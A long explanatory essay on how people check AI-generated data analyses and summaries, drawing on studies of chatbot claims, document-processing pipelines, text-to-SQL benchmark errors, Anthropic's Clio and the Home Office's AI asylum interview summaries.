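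A school maths problem includes every fact that the solution depends on, and the report on March complaints didn't.

The largest recent experiments on data analysis show how explanations can help and where they could backfire. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 90 people who had used AI chatbots and whose work involved data analysis. Each participant rated ten claims about visits to a shopping website from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the claims were wrong. A third of the participants saw only the claims, a third also saw the computer code behind them, and a third saw each claim beside a simple picture of the steps that produced it. For this last group, the tool had marked in red the wrong claims and the places where they went wrong.

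| What participants saw | Average rating of wrong claims | Average rating of right claims | Rating of the chatbot's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims only | 1.63 | 1.11 | 1.37 |
| Claims and code | 0.03 | 2.40 | 1.80 |
| Claims and steps, errors in red | −2.17 | 2.79 | 0.77 |

The people who saw only the claims, like someone who reads a summary without opening the source, rated the wrong claims slightly higher than the right ones. There were only four wrong claims, and they may have happened to sound convincing, but these people showed no ability to tell the wrong claims from the right ones.

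Seeing the code helped, but people were still undecided, on average, about the false claims (0.03). They also gave the chatbot 1.80 for reliability, even though four of its ten claims were wrong. The code was easy to misread. For example, the chatbot wrote that email brought in about 45% of visits by people aged 45 to 70, but the code had calculated the figure for all ages. Because the claim matched the number that the code printed, a reader could find the mistake only by noticing that the code lacked a line selecting the age group.

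The steps with red marks look far better, but mostly because the tool had already found the errors. The result shows that people believe a tool that tells them which claims are wrong and why, but not that they would find the same errors in unmarked steps. Law and colleagues measured people's opinions of each claim rather than their decisions, and they warn that someone who recognises a false claim may still not know how to correct it.

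Their other experiment, with 90 different people, used ten claims that were all correct. Showing the code raised the average rating from 0.93 to 2.44, and showing the steps raised it to 2.55. That is good when the claims are true, but the same display could mislead readers of the billing report. The steps would be "select tickets dated March", "select billing" and "count: 420". The count is correct, so a tool that compared the claim with the table would mark nothing in red. If readers reacted as they did to the correct claims, the display would make them more confident that complaints had risen, when they hadn't. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it is a serious worry for companies that offer citations and visible steps as their answer to the problem of trust.

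*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) shows a hint of the same effect. The researchers built a spreadsheet agent that stops after each important step so that the user can inspect or change it, and compared it with an ordinary one. The 16 participants understood the work better with the new agent, judging by how fully they could explain it afterwards. They noticed 2.12 problems per session, compared with 1.75 with the ordinary agent, although the new agent itself pointed out some of these. They completed about the same share of the task correctly with both, 53% and 50%. One participant trusted the new agent more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking it. Sabouri and colleagues argue that people should take part in the work as it happens instead of reviewing it at the end. Their results support this as a way to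 help people follow the work, but provide little evidence that it makes spreadsheets more correct.

### Would newer models change the result?

Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024, and current models probably make far fewer of the mistakes that Virk and Liu recorded. No one seems to have repeated their survey with a current model and a larger sample. The model's age matters less for whether people notice mistakes. Zhou and Law and their colleagues planted the errors in their experiments, so a better model would not have made those errors any easier to see.

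Newer models still make mistakes. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) compared a frontier model with human experts on a task that required writing code to analyse data. The experts did better on average, and their results varied less. The model's greater variation is a particular problem for checkers, because a run of good answers is weaker evidence that the next one will be good.

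Recent studies of related tasks also found little checking. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little experience of making charts used ChatGPT to make some. Eight of them linked their trust to how clear the charts looked, even when the charts had design flaws they had not recognised. The researchers saw only three attempts to verify the data. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people supervised Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a computer for the user. Person and agent together got 1 of 9 attempts wrong on one task, 5 of 10 on another and 10 of 12 on the third. Three participants had doubts about what the agent was doing but decided not to check.

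As models improve, the kinds of errors they make will probably change. Testing a single price when the question gives a range is a failure to follow the question, and models have become much better at following questions. If the Eon benchmark is a guide, errors that come from misleading records will disappear more slowly, and readers can't find those by thinking harder about the explanation. If Virk and Liu's survey were repeated with a current model, there might therefore be fewer flaws in total, but readers might catch a smaller share of them.

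### What would isolate data knowledge

Some evidence shows how people check an AI's work when they do know the data. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) observed ten scientists using Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for scientific analysis, on their own tissue images. All ten went back to images to assess the agent's work, and they judged what they saw by what they knew of the tissue. Four opened the data in napari, a separate image viewer. One of them had asked the agent to check how it had outlined the cells and received charts and counts, but said these were not what was needed and wanted to see the outlines on the actual cells.

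One would hope an informed checker would behave this way. But the study can't show how many mistakes the scientists missed or how much their knowledge helped, because Hugie and colleagues planted no errors and had no comparison group of biologists working on someone else's data.

A proper test needs a mix of correct reports and reports with planted errors, because someone who rejects everything would catch every error. In *EduPanel* (2026), an example from another field, experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, so a fair comparison between two groups has to use errors of similar size.

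To isolate the effect of knowing the data, researchers could take a real dataset with known quirks and plant two kinds of error in reports about it. Some errors, such as a wrong total, would be visible to anyone with the source. Others would depend on the quirks, such as the re-imported tickets. All participants would have the same source access, layout, warning and time. A random half would first read a briefing on how the company collected and changed the data, including a dozen caveats, only a few of them relevant to the reports. The other half would read an equally long text about the company's products. If the briefing raised the catch rate for the second kind of error but not the first, data knowledge would be the likely reason. If it raised both, it might just have made people more careful.

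A briefing is a weak substitute for years of working with a dataset, so a second design would use real insiders. Analysts from two companies would each check reports, half about their own company's data and half about the other's. Because each analyst would be both an insider and an outsider, differences in skill or effort between people would largely cancel out. The main difficulties would be persuading two companies to share their data and finding quirks in each dataset that were about equally hard to spot.

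Either design would need far more people than Virk and Liu had. Suppose a briefing raised the catch rate for one planted error from 20% to 40%, and each person judged one report with that error. Researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

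## How do tools that summarise thousands of records hide their mistakes?

Someone who doubts an AI summary of one interview can compare it with the transcript. This is much harder with a report on thousands of records, because the model that wrote the report usually hasn't read them. It worked from the output of an earlier step in the pipeline, which may itself have worked from another step's output, so a mistake made early on looks like data by the time it reaches the last step.

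### From course reviews to a report

*Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* explains pipelines with the example of an analyst who wants to know what students complain about in their course reviews. The pipeline sends each review to the model separately, with instructions to list the complaints and supporting quotations. The model then compares complaints from different reviews and merges those that mean the same thing, so that "professor talks too fast" and "professor speaks quickly" become one theme. Finally, the pipeline groups the reviews by theme, and the model writes a short report on each group.

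Extraction can go wrong even if the model invents nothing. The model may miss a one-sentence complaint in a long, mostly cheerful review. Later steps then receive nothing from that review, just as if it contained no complaints. The model may also attach a genuine quotation to the wrong claim. In a study of people using DocWrangler, the model listed "muscle aches" among a patient's symptoms, but only the doctor had mentioned them, in a question. Checking that the phrase appeared in the transcript would not have caught the mistake.

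Summarising tools can miscount complaints by merging different ones or by failing to merge those that mean the same thing. Two study participants built pipelines that turned distinct complaints such as "knee pain" and "back pain" into "pain". Both replaced that step with ordinary code that matched exact wording, which kept the two complaints apart but also counted "knee pain" and "pain in the knee" as different symptoms. Errors like these can reorder a list of priorities. Suppose 50 students say that the professor talks too fast, 45 others say that the professor speaks quickly, and 70 complain about grading. If the pipeline fails to merge the two complaints about speed, it ranks grading first instead of second, and either list looks reasonable.

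A model writing the final reports can make the usual mistakes of AI summaries, such as stating a finding too broadly. But even if it makes no mistakes at this stage, a report could still be wrong if the list of themes it summarises is wrong. A checker who compared the report with that list would not find the error.

### A billing report in which every quotation is genuine

In this invented example, a software company has 1,000 customer reviews, 800 short ones from individuals and 200 long ones from business customers. Eighty reviews in each group contain a complaint about billing. The pipeline finds 90% of these complaints in the short reviews but only 60% in the long reviews, which cover many subjects. It never invents a complaint.

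| | Short reviews | Long business reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Billing complaints | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Complaints the pipeline finds | 72 | 48 | 120 |
| Complaints the pipeline misses | 8 | 32 | 40 |

The report gives 120 billing complaints instead of 160, and it puts business customers' share of them at 40% (48 of 120) instead of 50%. Billing complaints actually appear in 40% of business reviews and 10% of individual reviews, but the report puts these rates at 24% and 9%, which makes the gap look much smaller.

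A manager who looks up all 120 quotations will find each one in a review that does complain about billing. The 40 missing complaints are in reviews that the report does not quote, so to find them the manager has to read the reviews and check whether the report includes each billing complaint.

An overall accuracy score would not reveal the problem either. The pipeline is right about whether a review mentions billing in 960 of 1,000 cases, or 96%. But most reviews do not mention billing, so a pipeline that found no billing complaints at all would still score 84%.

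The business share is wrong because the pipeline misses more complaints in one group than in the other. If it found 75% of the complaints in both groups, it would find 60 in each, and the share would be correct even though the total would still be 120. An analyst who knew the two rates could correct the counts, since 72 ÷ 0.9 and 48 ÷ 0.6 both give 80. But to learn the rates, someone has to suspect that the groups differ and then read reviews from each. An account manager who knows how business customers write might suspect this, but an engineer looking at the finished report has no particular reason to.

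Improving the pipeline can create a false trend. Suppose the company switches to a model that finds every complaint, while customers complain as often as before. Billing complaints will seem to rise by a third, from 120 to 160, and those from business customers by two thirds, from 48 to 80. The company can avoid this by running the old reviews through the new model before comparing the two periods, but someone has to tell the analyst that the model has changed.

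### How people check pipelines while building them

Someone who had read the reviews would know that the long ones cover several subjects and could write the instructions accordingly. But people build pipelines because they don't have time to read everything. The DocWrangler paper describes this as a circular difficulty, since users need to understand their data to write a good pipeline but need a pipeline to get that understanding.

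DocWrangler is meant to make the circle easier to manage by showing documents and model outputs together, with space for notes. Ten people used it for at least 40 minutes each, on material such as medical transcripts and presidential debates. All had used language models before, and most worked in data science. None read through the documents first. They started by writing instructions for the model and revised them when they saw the results.

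This taught them a good deal. One participant, a doctor, noticed that back pain kept coming up, went back to the transcripts to see the context, and added a note explaining the difference between acute and chronic pain. But outputs are a poor guide to what a model has missed, and most of the participants' methods of checking relied on outputs:

- Two participants asked the model to explain its reasoning alongside its answers.
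- One had the model summarise the information it had extracted, so that there was less to read. Another used a summary to check an earlier step without reading all of its output.
- Six turned open questions into categories, which are easier to scan or chart. One of them asked whether patients trusted their doctors, got "true" for every transcript, and switched to a five-point scale.

A chart is a good way to catch an obvious failure, such as a tool answering "true" every time. But in the billing example, the chart would show 72 complaints from individuals and 48 from businesses, which looks normal. Asking for another AI summary saves reading time, but the user then has to trust that summary too.

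All ten participants recognised that they spent a lot of time checking. One considered adding a step to check the previous one, then realised they would have to read many outputs to work out what to check for, and do so again after every change.

DocWrangler also has a model look at five outputs after each run and warn the user about possible problems. Participants found it much easier to confirm a specific warning about missing information than to search for omissions themselves. But if the sample documents are too long for the model to take in at once, DocWrangler cuts text from the middle of each one, and that cut could easily remove a single sentence about billing.

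The researchers planted no errors, so the study can't show how many mistakes people missed. They also recruited participants from an online community for users of the underlying software, and other people might check less or differently.

A public version of DocWrangler logged more than 1,500 pipeline runs in two months. Three quarters of the pipelines had no more than two steps, but 5% had more than five, and a few had over 30. The logs include what people ran and changed but not what they read, so they are weak evidence of how carefully people checked the outputs. In over half of the 150 cases where people asked the tool to improve their instructions, they had written no notes on the outputs. They may not have looked closely, but people can read without taking notes. One user who did leave a note wrote "MAP THEM ALL SYSTEMATICALLY!!!!!!!", apparently after noticing gaps.

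The researchers analysed these records with DocWrangler itself and checked 50 of the results by hand. Their findings about what people used the tool for may therefore have the same kind of gaps as other summaries the tool produces.

### Queries that run and return the wrong number

Tools that answer questions from a database may have fewer steps, but they can hide mistakes just as well. The model writes a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and a program runs it. The program returns an error message if the query names a column that doesn't exist, but if the query is valid and answers a different question from the one the user asked, the program returns a number with no error message.

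Suppose a shop's order table contains one order for $100. The shop sent it in two parcels, so the shipments table has two rows for it. To work out sales by delivery city, a query has to join the tables, which means matching rows that share an order number. The $100 order now appears twice, and adding up the amounts gives $200. The total will also be too high if the order table includes cancelled orders and the query does not filter them out.

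Xu and colleagues, who built OpenAI's data tool, list faulty joins, misapplied filters and badly handled missing values among the common mistakes that "can silently invalidate results". Choosing the right table is also hard. One OpenAI employee described spending "tons of time" telling similar tables apart, because some include logged-out users and others don't. The tool investigates when an intermediate result looks wrong, for example when a query returns no rows. This check is useful, but it can miss errors that produce plausible results, such as a sales figure of $200 when the correct figure is $100.

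Anthropic (2026) describes how a growing business can accumulate tables until it has overlapping versions with inconsistent definitions. Its own results suggest that accuracy depends heavily on knowing which version to use. According to InfoQ (2026), Claude answered only 21% of Anthropic's internal analytics questions correctly until staff wrote down the company's definitions and ways of working for it, and more than 95% afterwards. A skilled analyst new to the company would probably do badly without that information too.

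In *Self-service data analytics in Slack*, Peng and Zhao (2026) credit the accuracy of about 95% to these written instructions, a controlled set of definitions and a suite of test questions. About one answer in 20 on such tests is still wrong, and a wrong answer may look exactly like a correct one.

### Mistakes in the answer keys

Even the people who write test questions for these tools often get the answers wrong. A typical test, or benchmark, contains a database, questions in ordinary English and a reference query that a human annotator wrote for each question. A tool passes a question if its query returns the same result as the reference query. BIRD and Spider are two of the most widely used benchmarks of this kind.

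*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 263 of 498 questions from BIRD (53%) and in 76 of 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer and harder version of Spider (63%). An AI tool flagged suspicious cases, and the researchers confirmed each fault themselves. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) reports that 68 of 200 random BIRD questions checked by hand were faulty (34%). The researchers also used an automatic detector to help estimate that 37% of BIRD's development set and 27% of Spider's are faulty.

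Fault rates in the other audits that Zhou and colleagues cite range from 7% to over 50%, partly because auditors disagree about what counts as a fault. Jin and colleagues also sampled BIRD's development set at random and corrected 48 of 100 questions, well above the 34% in the *SALUS* sample. Even specialists can find it difficult to decide whether a query is right. The two doctoral students who labelled the *SALUS* questions agreed on only 86% of them, and their professors settled the rest.

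These errors affect how good the tools appear to be. On the 100 questions that Jin and colleagues reviewed, the corrections raised the score of a system called CHESS from 62% to 81% and moved it from seventh place to joint first. Another system lost points on two questions because it had counted duplicates that it should have ignored. The annotator had made the same mistake, so the system's answers had matched the original answer key.

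*GBV-SQL* (2025) also suggests that a wrong answer can pass a test. Three graduate students audited Spider's development set and found 183 faulty items among the questions the paper's system had failed and 62 among those it had passed. A company that tests its tool against reference queries written by its staff, as OpenAI does, could also accept a wrong answer if the staff member and the model misunderstand a table in the same way.

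A faulty query can still give the right answer, so running it does not always reveal the fault. One BIRD question asks which driver had the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The annotator's query sorted the lap times as text, which puts "2:05" after "11:00" because 2 comes after 1. A two-minute lap would then count as slower than an eleven-minute one. The query still gave the right answer on the laps in the database, so Jin and colleagues added a fictional lap of just over eleven minutes to expose the error. They had to alter the data for six of their 100 questions because a wrong query could otherwise have passed. A company's query can also give the right answer for months, then give a wrong one when an unusual record arrives.

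### How much of this is ignorance of the data?

Jin and colleagues sorted the faults into four kinds. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one question can have several faults.

| Kind of fault | Share of faulty BIRD questions | Share of faulty Spider 2.0-Snow questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not fit the data or how the tables are organised | 58% | 58% | It looks up who edited a post, when the question is about who owns it |
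| The query does not do what the question asks | 29% | 49% | It leaves out a filter that the question calls for |
| The question is ambiguous | 30% | 24% | "Doctor's diagnosis" could come from either of two tables |
| The annotator got the subject wrong | 11% | 12% | "K-12" appears as grades 1 to 12, without kindergarten |

Jin and colleagues attribute the most common kind of error to a limited understanding of the data or its structure. For example, in a database of Californian schools, a column called "rtype" shows whether a row describes a school or a whole district. Questions about schools need a filter on that column, but several reference queries leave it out. The database's documentation wrongly described the column as "unuseful", which could mislead any person or model that relied on it.

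However, the 58% is only an indirect measure of ignorance. Jin and colleagues put a fault in this category if they had to examine the database to find it, but an annotator who knew the database well could still have made some of these mistakes through haste, for example by forgetting to remove duplicates. The audits also don't report asking the annotators what they knew.

Other audits attribute more of the faults to plain errors in the queries. Zhou and colleagues classed 134 of the 166 faults in their test set (81%) as incorrect SQL, and only 15 as inconsistent data or misread subject matter. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a 15-day effort to correct BIRD by hand, in which the largest group of corrections changed only the query. The most common query error was logic that did not match the question. But these categories don't explain why the errors occurred. A query that omits the "rtype" filter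 is incorrect SQL even if the annotator left it out because they did not understand the column.

A second review did not fix the problem, which is the best evidence that it goes beyond carelessness. In November 2025, the BIRD team released a revised development set after a review by five doctoral students and industry engineers, who also drew on a year of user feedback. Of the 68 faults in the random *SALUS* sample, 47 remained unchanged. Zhou and colleagues blame the complexity of the subjects and the reviewers' fatigue, which they think also caused the original mistakes. BIRD covers 37 subject areas, so no reviewer could know them all well.

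Misunderstanding the data was probably the most common cause of the faults in BIRD, with carelessness and vague questions causing much of the rest. Companies may have an advantage in understanding their data, since their reviewers can ask the people who run the database.

Some faults remain hard to find even after several models have tried the same question. The *SALUS* detector compares the reference query with queries written by four models. It caught 127 of the 134 plain SQL errors but only 4 of the 7 cases in which the data was inconsistent, because every model was querying the same flawed tables. These numbers are small, but the explanation is convincing. Similarly, stray spaces in the text stored in Spider's flight database make many official queries fail, and a person reading those queries would see nothing wrong because the fault is in the data.

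### When people may not read the records

An engineer who doubts a billing report can usually open the reviews it summarises, but privacy rules sometimes prevent this. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to learn how people use Claude without having staff read users' conversations. Only a small number of authorised employees can open the conversations.

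Clio works much like the pipeline for course reviews. A model summarises what the user wanted from each conversation, leaving out private details, and the system groups similar summaries. A model then reads a sample of the summaries in each group and writes a title and description for the group. Another step arranges the groups under broader headings. Clio discards groups that involve too few people, and a further check removes descriptions that contain private information. Analysts see the groups and their sizes, which are several steps removed from what users typed.

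Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on artificial conversations whose subjects they already knew. They chose 20 broad subjects, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent narrower topics within each one and write conversations on those topics. This produced 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped them without being given their subjects. The researchers then gave it the 20 subjects and had it assign each group to one. It put 94% of the conversations under the right subject, compared with the 5% expected from guessing, and did about equally well in every language.

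That is good evidence that Clio can sort clear requests into known categories. It is weaker evidence that Clio would find the right categories itself, because the researchers supplied them. They also ran Clio without those categories, but judged the results only by whether they looked sensible. Most did, although Clio put many questions about geopolitics in a category that combined explaining complex topics with fixing technology problems.

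The artificial conversations were probably also easier for Clio to read than real ones, because Claude wrote each of them to fit one narrow topic and Clio itself uses Claude models. Real users change the subject, make jokes and refer to things that happened yesterday. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio may misread slang and miss sarcasm or recent news.

In a second test, which used 19,488 artificial conversations on harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues think this is partly because Claude's summaries of such material were evasive. But Claude had also written the conversations evasively, which made them worse as test material, and some of the categories overlapped. We therefore can't tell from the score how much of the fall Clio caused.

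In the most informative check, staff with permission read 200 real conversations and compared them with Claude's summaries. Half were a random sample, and half had set off Anthropic's automatic safety filters. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones. The main failure was that summaries of long conversations about several subjects sometimes left out some of the user's requests. This is the same mistake as in the billing example, and it would rarely appear in single-topic conversations. If some groups of users tend to have longer conversations, Clio may undercount those groups' requests.

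Summaries that left something out tended to keep the more harmful requests. This helps with finding abuse, but it could make harmful requests look more common than they are.

Clio also has difficulty with anything rare. It discards small groups to protect privacy, so an unusual and serious problem may never appear in its results. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent, and that its results need further checking before anyone bases a decision on them. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, authorised staff review suspicious groups, and the company does not ban accounts based on Clio's results alone.

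The models in these tests date from 2024, and newer ones probably leave out fewer requests. Anthropic could measure this with a harder test, using artificially generated long conversations with several requests each. It could make some requests more common among one group of users than another and check whether Clio detects the difference. Those conversations would still reflect Claude's idea of how people talk, so somebody would also have to read some real ones.

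## What happened when such summaries reached caseworkers and published reports?

Since April 2026, officials who decide asylum claims at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, have worked with AI summaries of claimants' interviews. During a pilot, Home Office specialists read every summary first and removed the bad ones. Since the rollout they have checked only a sample, and 22% of those summaries failed. Nobody has shown that a bad summary led to a wrong decision, but the Home Office hasn't published evidence that could rule this out.

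### The 2024 pilot

The transcript of an asylum interview can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns it into a short document meant to help caseworkers learn or recall a case. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week trials of the tool in the same two offices. In the first, 60 caseworkers used the summaries and 15 did not. In the second, 45 used them and 15 did not. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

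Technical specialists checked each summary for accuracy before any caseworker saw it. They judged 9% of the summaries to be inaccurate or missing information and removed them from the pilot, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The Home Office doesn't say how many summaries were removed, but it would be about 33 if the 334 logged cases are the ones whose summaries passed.

The summaries gave no references to the transcript. The designers left them out to keep the pilot technically simple, and the Home Office says it could reconsider this. Without references, a caseworker who doubts a sentence has to search the transcript for the passage behind it. If no passage supports the sentence, the caseworker can be sure of that only after reading the whole transcript.

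People in the later debate have often quoted one figure from the pilot, that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. It comes from a survey that 26 of the first 60 users answered, so it represents six people. By the same arithmetic, 20 people said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, 17 would keep using the tool and only 11 thought it gave the right amount of information. Since the other 34 users did not answer, the share of all 60 who lacked full confidence could have been anything from 10% to 67%. A survey after the second trial got six replies, which the Home Office left out of its analysis.

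Even a precise figure would be weak evidence of how accurate the summaries were. These users saw only summaries that specialists had already approved, so their doubts may have been about gaps the specialists missed, or may not have been about any specific problem.

### Where the 23 minutes came from

Caseworkers who used the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. That implies a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The caseworkers recorded their own times.

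The Home Office responds to worries about errors by saying that the tool makes no decisions. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, said that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide a claim, and that the summary is only an aid (Norris, 2026). If caseworkers do read everything, they have a good chance of noticing a mistake because they can compare the summary with its source.

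But caseworkers save those 23 minutes on reviewing the transcript, which is supposed to protect claimants from a bad summary. Sam Illingworth, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record (Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*). That is probably too strong, because people read a long document faster when they already know roughly what it contains, and some users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher on the claim. A caseworker could read every page in 49 minutes instead of 72 without missing anything.

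A caseworker could also skim the pages that the summary seemed to cover. It is unclear from the pilot whether caseworkers did this, because nobody recorded which pages they read. But some of the caseworkers interviewed said they saved hardly any time because the summaries had no references. Presumably they were trying to trace statements back to the transcript, as a careful checker would. If so, the caseworkers who saved the most time may have checked the least.

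None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed after the second trial thought the summary had influenced their decisions, but they could only report influence they were aware of. For example, a summary might leave out a claimant's statement on page 38 that the police came back a second time. A caseworker who skims that page won't feel that the summary has influenced anything.

The Home Office could settle much of this with a simple experiment. It could give caseworkers old cases with known outcomes, plant errors and omissions in some of the summaries, and check how often those mistakes appeared in the written decisions.

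### Did the pilot show that decisions were unaffected?

The Home Office also had reviewers score a sample of decisions from both groups using Calibre, the department's system for recording quality checks. A similar proportion passed in each group, and the reviewers linked none of the failures to the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions.

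This comparison excludes the cases that matter most, because the specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be bad. The pilot tested what happens when caseworkers receive summaries that an expert has approved, and it provides almost no information about what they do with a bad one.

The pilot was also too small to detect moderate harm. The Home Office does not say how many decisions the reviewers scored. Even if they scored all 429 logged cases, and 60% of decisions normally pass, the comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in pass rates only if the difference was at least about 16 percentage points, so it would probably have missed the harm from a tool that caused one decision in 20 to fail.

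It is also unclear whether a reviewer could have linked a failed decision to the tool. A decision that does not account for an important fact looks the same to the reviewer whether the caseworker overlooked the fact in the transcript or relied on a summary that omitted it.

The quality scores may also be unreliable. John Tuckett, the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, examined the Home Office's quality scoring in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), which covers June to December 2025. The inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions had met the department's quality standard in the year to October 2025. The Home Office's figure for the same period was 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the work of the technical specialists who score decisions, but some offices weren't doing these checks. In the offices that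 were, only 38% of the specialists' assessments were satisfactory. These figures are from after the pilot, and scoring a decision is a different task from checking a summary. Still, they make it hard to rely much on a finding that two groups had similar scores.

The inspection also gives reason to doubt that caseworkers always follow the rule that they must read everything. In a survey of 262 decision-makers, about 84% believed that senior managers put quantity ahead of quality. The department had raised its productivity targets in July 2025, when none of its main offices was meeting its quality target. Decision-makers typically left the job after about 11 months, so many can't have had long to learn what a complete account of a claim looks like. Tuckett did not test whether people skipped parts of transcripts, but under this pressure some caseworkers would probably use a summary to save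 more reading than the rules allow.

The transcripts are sometimes incomplete too. The inspectors found interviews in which officials had asked applicants to keep their answers short or had not properly explored important facts. More than 80% of the decision-makers surveyed thought the time allowed for interviews, normally two hours, was too short. The Home Office replied that since November 2024 it had allowed at least two and a half hours, and up to three where necessary. If an official cuts an applicant off, the transcript and a faithful summary of it will lack whatever the applicant was about to say, so comparing them won't reveal the gap.

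### The rollout in April 2026

The tool went into general use on 27 April 2026. A few days earlier, a member of Parliament had asked how the department would stop caseworkers from receiving inaccurate or incomplete summaries. Norris replied that caseworkers had to read all the evidence and that quality checks covered whether they had considered every document submitted with a claim. For a companion tool that searches official information about claimants' home countries, specialists were still running tests and staff could report errors to a dedicated inbox. The department was still "setting out" a similar approach for the summaries. In the pilot, the specialists had checked summaries before caseworkers used them, but Norris did not mention any such check for general use.

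Another written answer, the Home Office's *Asylum* of 20 April, gave the pilot's figures of 9% and 23% in response to a question about error rates. So a week before the launch, the department's public estimate of the tool's accuracy came from a pilot in two offices in 2024.

Most of what outsiders know about the months since then comes from the Open Rights Group, a British campaign group that wants the government to stop using AI in immigration decisions. It spent six months collecting information, helped by two members of Parliament who put questions to ministers. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Home Office has said publicly only that it uses a large language model. GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, and it is one of the models that Peters and Chin-Yee found to state medical findings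 too broadly.

### The 203 checked summaries

Between April and July 2026, specialists at the Home Office checked 203 summaries. They passed 139 and failed 45, according to the freedom of information response that Illingworth quotes. Illingworth doesn't explain what happened to the other 19.

The most likely explanation involves a second review, which covers summaries that fail the first check and any that someone flags. By the time of the response, 56 had been through it. Only 45 had failed the first check, so at least 11 of the 56 had not. Those 11 may be among the missing 19, if the specialists had marked them as doubtful instead of passing or failing them. The other eight might have been waiting for their second review. This fits the totals, but it is a guess, which the Home Office could easily confirm or correct.

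How bad the result looks depends on what happened to the 19:

| Assumption about the 19 | Share that failed the first check |
|---|---|
| All were acceptable | 22% (45 of 203) |
| Nobody gave them a verdict, so they don't count | 24% (45 of 184) |
| All were bad | 32% (64 of 203) |

In the second review, 30 of the 56 summaries failed. If all 45 of the original failures were among the 56, at least 15 of them did not fail again. Perhaps the second reviewers were more lenient or applied a different test, or competent reviewers disagreed about what makes a summary unusable. The Open Rights Group found the procedure unclear, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a news article about the full report. The group gives failure rates of 22% for the first stage and 15% for the second (30 of 203). The failures overlap,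 so the percentages can't be added together.

### How the marking form treats omissions

The specialists score each summary on five criteria. In September 2026 the Home Office said that a summary fails if a specialist considers it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it 2 or less for consistency, which measures whether its facts are right. A summary does not fail for a low score on another criterion, relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview.

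This is Illingworth's main criticism, and it is a serious one. Omissions are the errors caseworkers are least likely to notice, so the specialists' check ought to be strictest about them. The form can still fail a summary for an omission indirectly. If a summary left out the reason a claimant fled, a sensible specialist would surely call it useless for getting to know the case, and it would fail. The form is less likely to catch a partial omission. If a summary explained why the claimant fled but left out an earlier arrest, a specialist could reasonably find it useful and consistent, mark it down for relevance and pass it.

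The Home Office must have the relevance scores, because the specialists fill them in. Publishing them would show how many of the 139 summaries that passed left out something important.

### Was it really 0.3%?

The Open Rights Group states that the specialists checked just 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. They checked 203 summaries, but the total is an estimate because the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many the tool produced. The Electronic Immigration Network puts the total at about 70,000 cases, a figure Illingworth reaches by multiplying an average of 17,515 cases a month by four.

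The specialists probably checked more than 0.3% of the summaries. The tool started on 27 April, so the period is closer to three months than four, and a case that the department handles in a given month doesn't necessarily include an interview that month. A total of 70,000 summaries is possible because new claims arrive all the time, but it seems high. It is more than the whole queue of people waiting for a first decision, which Tuckett puts at about 58,500 in October 2025. If the tool had produced 20,000 summaries, the specialists would have checked 1% of them.

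Correcting the figure to 1% does little to strengthen the Home Office's case, because caseworkers would still have received 99 of every 100 summaries without a specialist having read them.

### Why 9% and 22% are not directly comparable

The Open Rights Group describes the new failure rate as significantly higher than the pilot's. The tool may well do worse in general use, but the two checks differed in several ways.

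| | Pilot | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Two offices | All asylum caseworkers |
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
| Grounds for rejecting a summary | Inaccurate, or missing information | Not useful, or a low score for consistency |
| Result | 9% rejected | 22% failed the first check, and 15% the second |

The pilot and the newer test reject summaries on different grounds, which could skew a comparison between them in either direction. Missing information alone was enough to reject a summary in the pilot but isn't in the newer test. However, a badly organised summary that was accurate and complete could pass the pilot's test and fail the newer one as not useful.

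The failure rate also depends on how the specialists chose the 203. The Open Rights Group calls the exercise "dip sampling", which usually means checking a few cases. If the specialists picked long or complicated interviews, they would expect more failures than in an ordinary batch. If they picked at random and the true rate was 9%, 45 failures in 203 would be far too many for chance to explain, but the change in the test could still explain them. The mix of cases and the instructions given to the model may also have changed since 2024.

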